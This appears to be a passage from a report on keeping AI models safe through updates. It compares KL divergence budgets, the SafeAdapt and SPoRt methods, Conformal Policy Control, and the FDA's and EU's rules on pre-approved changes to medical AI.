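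Such a certificate is additive, like Pinsker's inequality. If at most 5% of decisions have changed, a harm rate can have risen by up to five percentage points. Small differences in how a server groups requests change 0.4% to 1.2% of decisions, so the method can't certify that much less than 1% of decisions have changed. It certified nothing for open-ended chat, because regrouping requests changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the same model's answers.

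### Updates with a proof of safety

Some researchers build the safety requirement into the update itself. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, do this for small reinforcement learning agents that move around a grid, for example across a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The method has three steps:

1. List every situation in which some action could lead to harm, and mark the safe actions.
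2. Find a range for each of the network's weights such that, for any combination of weights within the ranges, the agent's preferred action in every listed situation is a safe one. The proof uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the highest and lowest value that each part of the network could produce.
3. Train on the new task, and after each step move any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

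The developer therefore knows before training begins that every version of the agent it can produce is safe on the original task. In the experiments, agents trained with a soft penalty for moving away from the old weights stopped following the safety rules. Anisimov and colleagues explain that a strong enough reward can override such a penalty, which is also a weakness of KL penalties.

SafeAdapt's evidence comes from checking the unsafe actions, not from a divergence limit. It uses that check to choose a region of allowed models. A KL budget, by contrast, allows every model within a certain distance, whatever it does. SafeAdapt depends on conditions that a language model doesn't meet. Someone has to be able to list the dangerous situations and label the unsafe actions in each, and the agent must always take its preferred action, whereas a chat model usually samples its words at random. The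 interval bounds also become looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the region that the method can certify. The proof covers only the old task, so it doesn't show that the agent behaves safely on the new one.

The same paper describes an earlier method, SPoRt, that limits how much more likely each action can become. SPoRt's upper bound on the probability of a violation grows with the length of the task and guarantees nothing for long tasks, for the same reason that per-token caps fail over long answers.

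*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a divergence limit as evidence, because it combines a likelihood-ratio cap with test results. Prinster and colleagues point out that users want to control risk, but most algorithms make users choose a divergence budget or penalty strength and find out by trial and error what risk it produces. In their method, the user sets the tolerable risk. The software takes judged outputs from a safe model and weights each by how much more likely the new model is to produce it. It then finds the loosest cap for which the estimated risk, plus a margin for error, is tolerable both at that cap and at every stricter cap it evaluates. When the system runs, it rejects some of the new model's outputs so that the rest stay within the cap.

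This guarantee holds for a finite sample and doesn't require the developer to understand the harm in advance. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, among other tasks, where the tolerable error rates are far above one in a million. The usual shortage of data would limit the method for very rare harms, because its margin for error allows for the next output being a failure. A tolerance of one in a million would therefore require at least about a million judged outputs from the safe model.

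### Rules on pre-approved changes

Medical regulators have dealt with learning systems for longer than most. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes their "update problem", which is whether to approve one fixed version of an algorithm or an algorithm that keeps changing. The older rules were designed for products that stay the same after approval, such as drugs.

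The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek advance approval for future changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan, a process Congress gave a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers devices that update automatically as well as those that people update. The version issued in August 2025 also explains which changes still need a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

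The protocol must specify in advance how each modification will be tested and the criteria for passing. The test data should be independent of the training data and represent the patients who will use the device. A manufacturer could propose a divergence threshold as one of the criteria, but would have to show that it keeps the device safe and effective. For a rare harm, the manufacturer would again have to account for the 1.2%. If a manufacturer releases an update that fails its criteria, the FDA can treat the release as a deviation from the plan and may seize the product.

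US law also guards against one form of gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a medical device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before those changes. This keeps the reference fixed, as a developer should when measuring divergence over many updates.

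The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. As Usama and Qadir summarise it, changes that result from learning don't require a new assessment if the provider predetermined them in the original one. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that the Act classes most medical AI as high-risk and that such products must also meet the existing rules for medical devices.

Neither system gives a divergence limit special weight as evidence. Usama and Qadir argue that both assume there is evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would. A KL budget for the whole model can't provide that evidence, because it measures how much the model changed without showing where. Measuring divergence separately inside and outside the declared area would come closer, and a rise outside it would give the regulator a reason to ask for new tests.
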